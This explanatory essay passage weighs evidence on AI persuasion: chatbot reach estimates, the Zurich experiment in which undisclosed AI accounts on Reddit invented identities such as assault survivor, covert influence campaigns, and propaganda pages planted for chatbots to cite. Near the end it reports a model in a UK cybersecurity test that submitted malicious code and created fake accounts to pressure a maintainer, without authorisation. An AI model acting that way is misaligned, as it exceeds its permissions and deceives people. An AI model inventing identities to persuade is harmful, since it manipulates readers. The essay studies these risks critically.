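To estimate how many people a political chatbot could reach, Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who would talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.88 per cent) wrote at least two messages. In a separate survey experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later.

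Suppose a campaign showed the same advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults:

1. About 1.15 million of them (130 million × 73/8,253) would have a conversation.
2. If 5 per cent of those changed sides, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.
3. That is 0.04 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement.

A more persuasive chatbot would help less than one might expect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 percentage points immediately after the conversation, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The older chatbot's immediate effect was about 13 points. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the campaign would gain about 90,000 votes instead of 57,000. Even a chatbot that persuaded everyone it talked to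 could not gain more than 1.15 million votes.

The 2025 study also estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. For video, the researchers assumed that only 1 per cent of the effect measured in a survey would survive in the real world, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, video would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

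The multiplication also assumes that people who respond to an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants. Chen and colleagues doubt this, because the people they recruited through Meta seemed less engaged in their conversations.

### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

Unlike Velez and colleagues, who had their participants' consent, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, even partly. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

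The team's unsigned summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the methods. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best, which the account posted after a random delay. One version used only the post. A personalised version also used the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

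| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

#### What the comparison leaves out

The team randomly decided which version of the AI would answer a post, but not whether an AI or a human would. Its figure for ordinary users averages all their direct replies, including careless ones, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts. A fairer test would have assigned some posts at random to people who took similar care over their replies. The team also made a stricter comparison with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised version had a higher success rate than 99 per cent of them, so careless human replies probably don't explain the whole gap.

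The team also left out posts that users later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would have been about 6.6 per cent, still more than twice the rate for ordinary users, so the deletions are unlikely to explain the result either.

Generalising from the forum to other places is harder because its members ask strangers to argue them out of their views. The accounts therefore had a willing audience, which a political campaign would have to pay for. A delta can also mark a small concession, and nobody checked whether the changes of mind lasted.

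#### Invented identities

The accounts hid that they were AI and invented personal histories. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another said it had been a surrogate mother. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. In 42.9 per cent, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience like military service. For authority, about 65 per cent appealed to personal experience and 75 per cent to outside sources such as laws or research, while only 4 per cent cited formal credentials.

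In earlier studies of the same forum, most human replies made no claim to authority. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies to the same posts, so differences in topic may explain part of the contrast.

Comments that invent personal experience misrepresent the evidence in a way that readers can hardly check. If a commenter claims to have survived an assault, readers cannot politely ask for proof. These comments therefore fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation better than the remarks about UBI do. It is unknown whether the lies helped to win deltas, because the experiment had no version without them, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments that won deltas with those that did not.

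#### The response

The forum bans undisclosed AI accounts, and the team told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators informed users in April 2025, called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and filed a complaint with the university. They objected especially to the profiling of users and to bots that posed as trauma counsellors or victims of assault. The researchers had also falsely told the models, in their instructions, that the users had given informed consent.

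The researchers replied that the importance of the subject justified breaking the forum's rules, and that one of them had reviewed every comment before it was posted. The university's ethics committee formally warned the project leader but judged the harm minor and did not oppose publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The team then decided not to publish.

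### Campaigns and planted sources

Covert campaigns already use AI, but evidence that they persuade anyone is scarce. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists cases reported in the past year. State-linked groups used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Extremists used it to expand recruitment, and influence operations used it to produce content quickly in many languages. The institute notes that these examples do not show how effective the influence was.

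*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from 2024. OpenAI scored five operations on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. None scored above 2, meaning that none gained traction with a real audience. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These campaigns used much older models, and OpenAI can report only the operations it detects.

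Tadepalli also describes an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed any minds, but gives no measurement of their effect.

#### Propaganda written for chatbots

A campaign can also try to influence what chatbots tell people. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a propagandist can publish pages that look authoritative and wait for a chatbot to repeat their claims. Users who trust the chatbot may never learn who wrote the source, and the chatbot's operator may not know either.

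The British think tank Demos tested five leading AI models with material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under international sanctions. Its lead researcher summarises the results in *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026). Of the models' 3,000 responses, 16.6 per cent served the operation's aim. Another 30.9 per cent engaged with its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. The responses cited the operation's content through 437 different links, which made one source look like many.

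These figures measure what the models wrote, not what users came to believe. Under the receive-and-accept model, we would also need to know how many people ask questions that lead a chatbot to this material and how much the answers change their minds. A chatbot could repeat a claim in a sixth of its answers on a subject that hardly anyone asks about. Still, the propagandist doesn't have to get the attention of people who do ask, which was the main cost of Chen and colleagues' advertising campaign.

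#### Deception that nobody ordered

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute had not authorised this, and reported that no harm resulted. The model was trying to solve a technical challenge, so the case shows that a model can use covert influence in pursuit of a goal unrelated to persuasion.

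### Whether the large effects are missing

In experiments, AI models now change opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. Tadepalli argues that if this ability carried over to the real world, its effects should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that. Yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, so the advertising produced no visible late swing to the Republicans.

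Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy because their participants have agreed to a long, detailed conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Results from one campaign that used chatbots to text voters support both arguments. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 1 in 300 of the voters targeted.

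The election result is weaker evidence. Advertisements made with AI lack the conversation that makes chatbots persuasive. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. In the worked example above, a campaign that reaches 130 million people gains 57,000 votes, an effect about a hundredth the size of a four-point polling error. The midterms are therefore evidence against a very large effect, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

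*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not* (Linch, 2026) places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional, and gives the apparent lack of real-world impact more weight than the experiments. But Linch considers the Reddit experiment unusually realistic because it was unethical, since real manipulators would also lie about who they are. Ethical rules keep most researchers from testing such methods, so their experiments may underestimate what an unscrupulous operator could achieve.

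In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI's ability to manipulate people is within the human range today but could soon exceed it. This forecast is compatible with Tadepalli's account of the present. Under the receive-and-accept model, greater ability would matter most where AI systems already have people's attention.

Velez and colleagues add that even small effects could matter in a close election. If 30 per cent of voters used the same biased assistant, and it moved 1 in 100 of them from one side to the other, the vote share would shift by 0.3 points and the margin between the two sides by 0.6 points, enough to decide some races. However, the margin of error for their estimate of 1 percentage point includes zero, and they would expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue.

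Popular chatbots already have their users' attention, which is the best reply to the argument about attention. The UBI experiment tested this case, and the assistant still had few chances to talk about politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation, according to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite. People who ask a chatbot how to vote do give it a chance to influence them, but those who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged than average, and the opinions of engaged people tend to be the hardest to change.

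Tadepalli limits the argument to politics and social media, and it does not carry over easily to commercial advice. People who ask a chatbot what to buy have already given it their attention, and outsiders have no equivalent of an election result to show whether the chatbot steered them.
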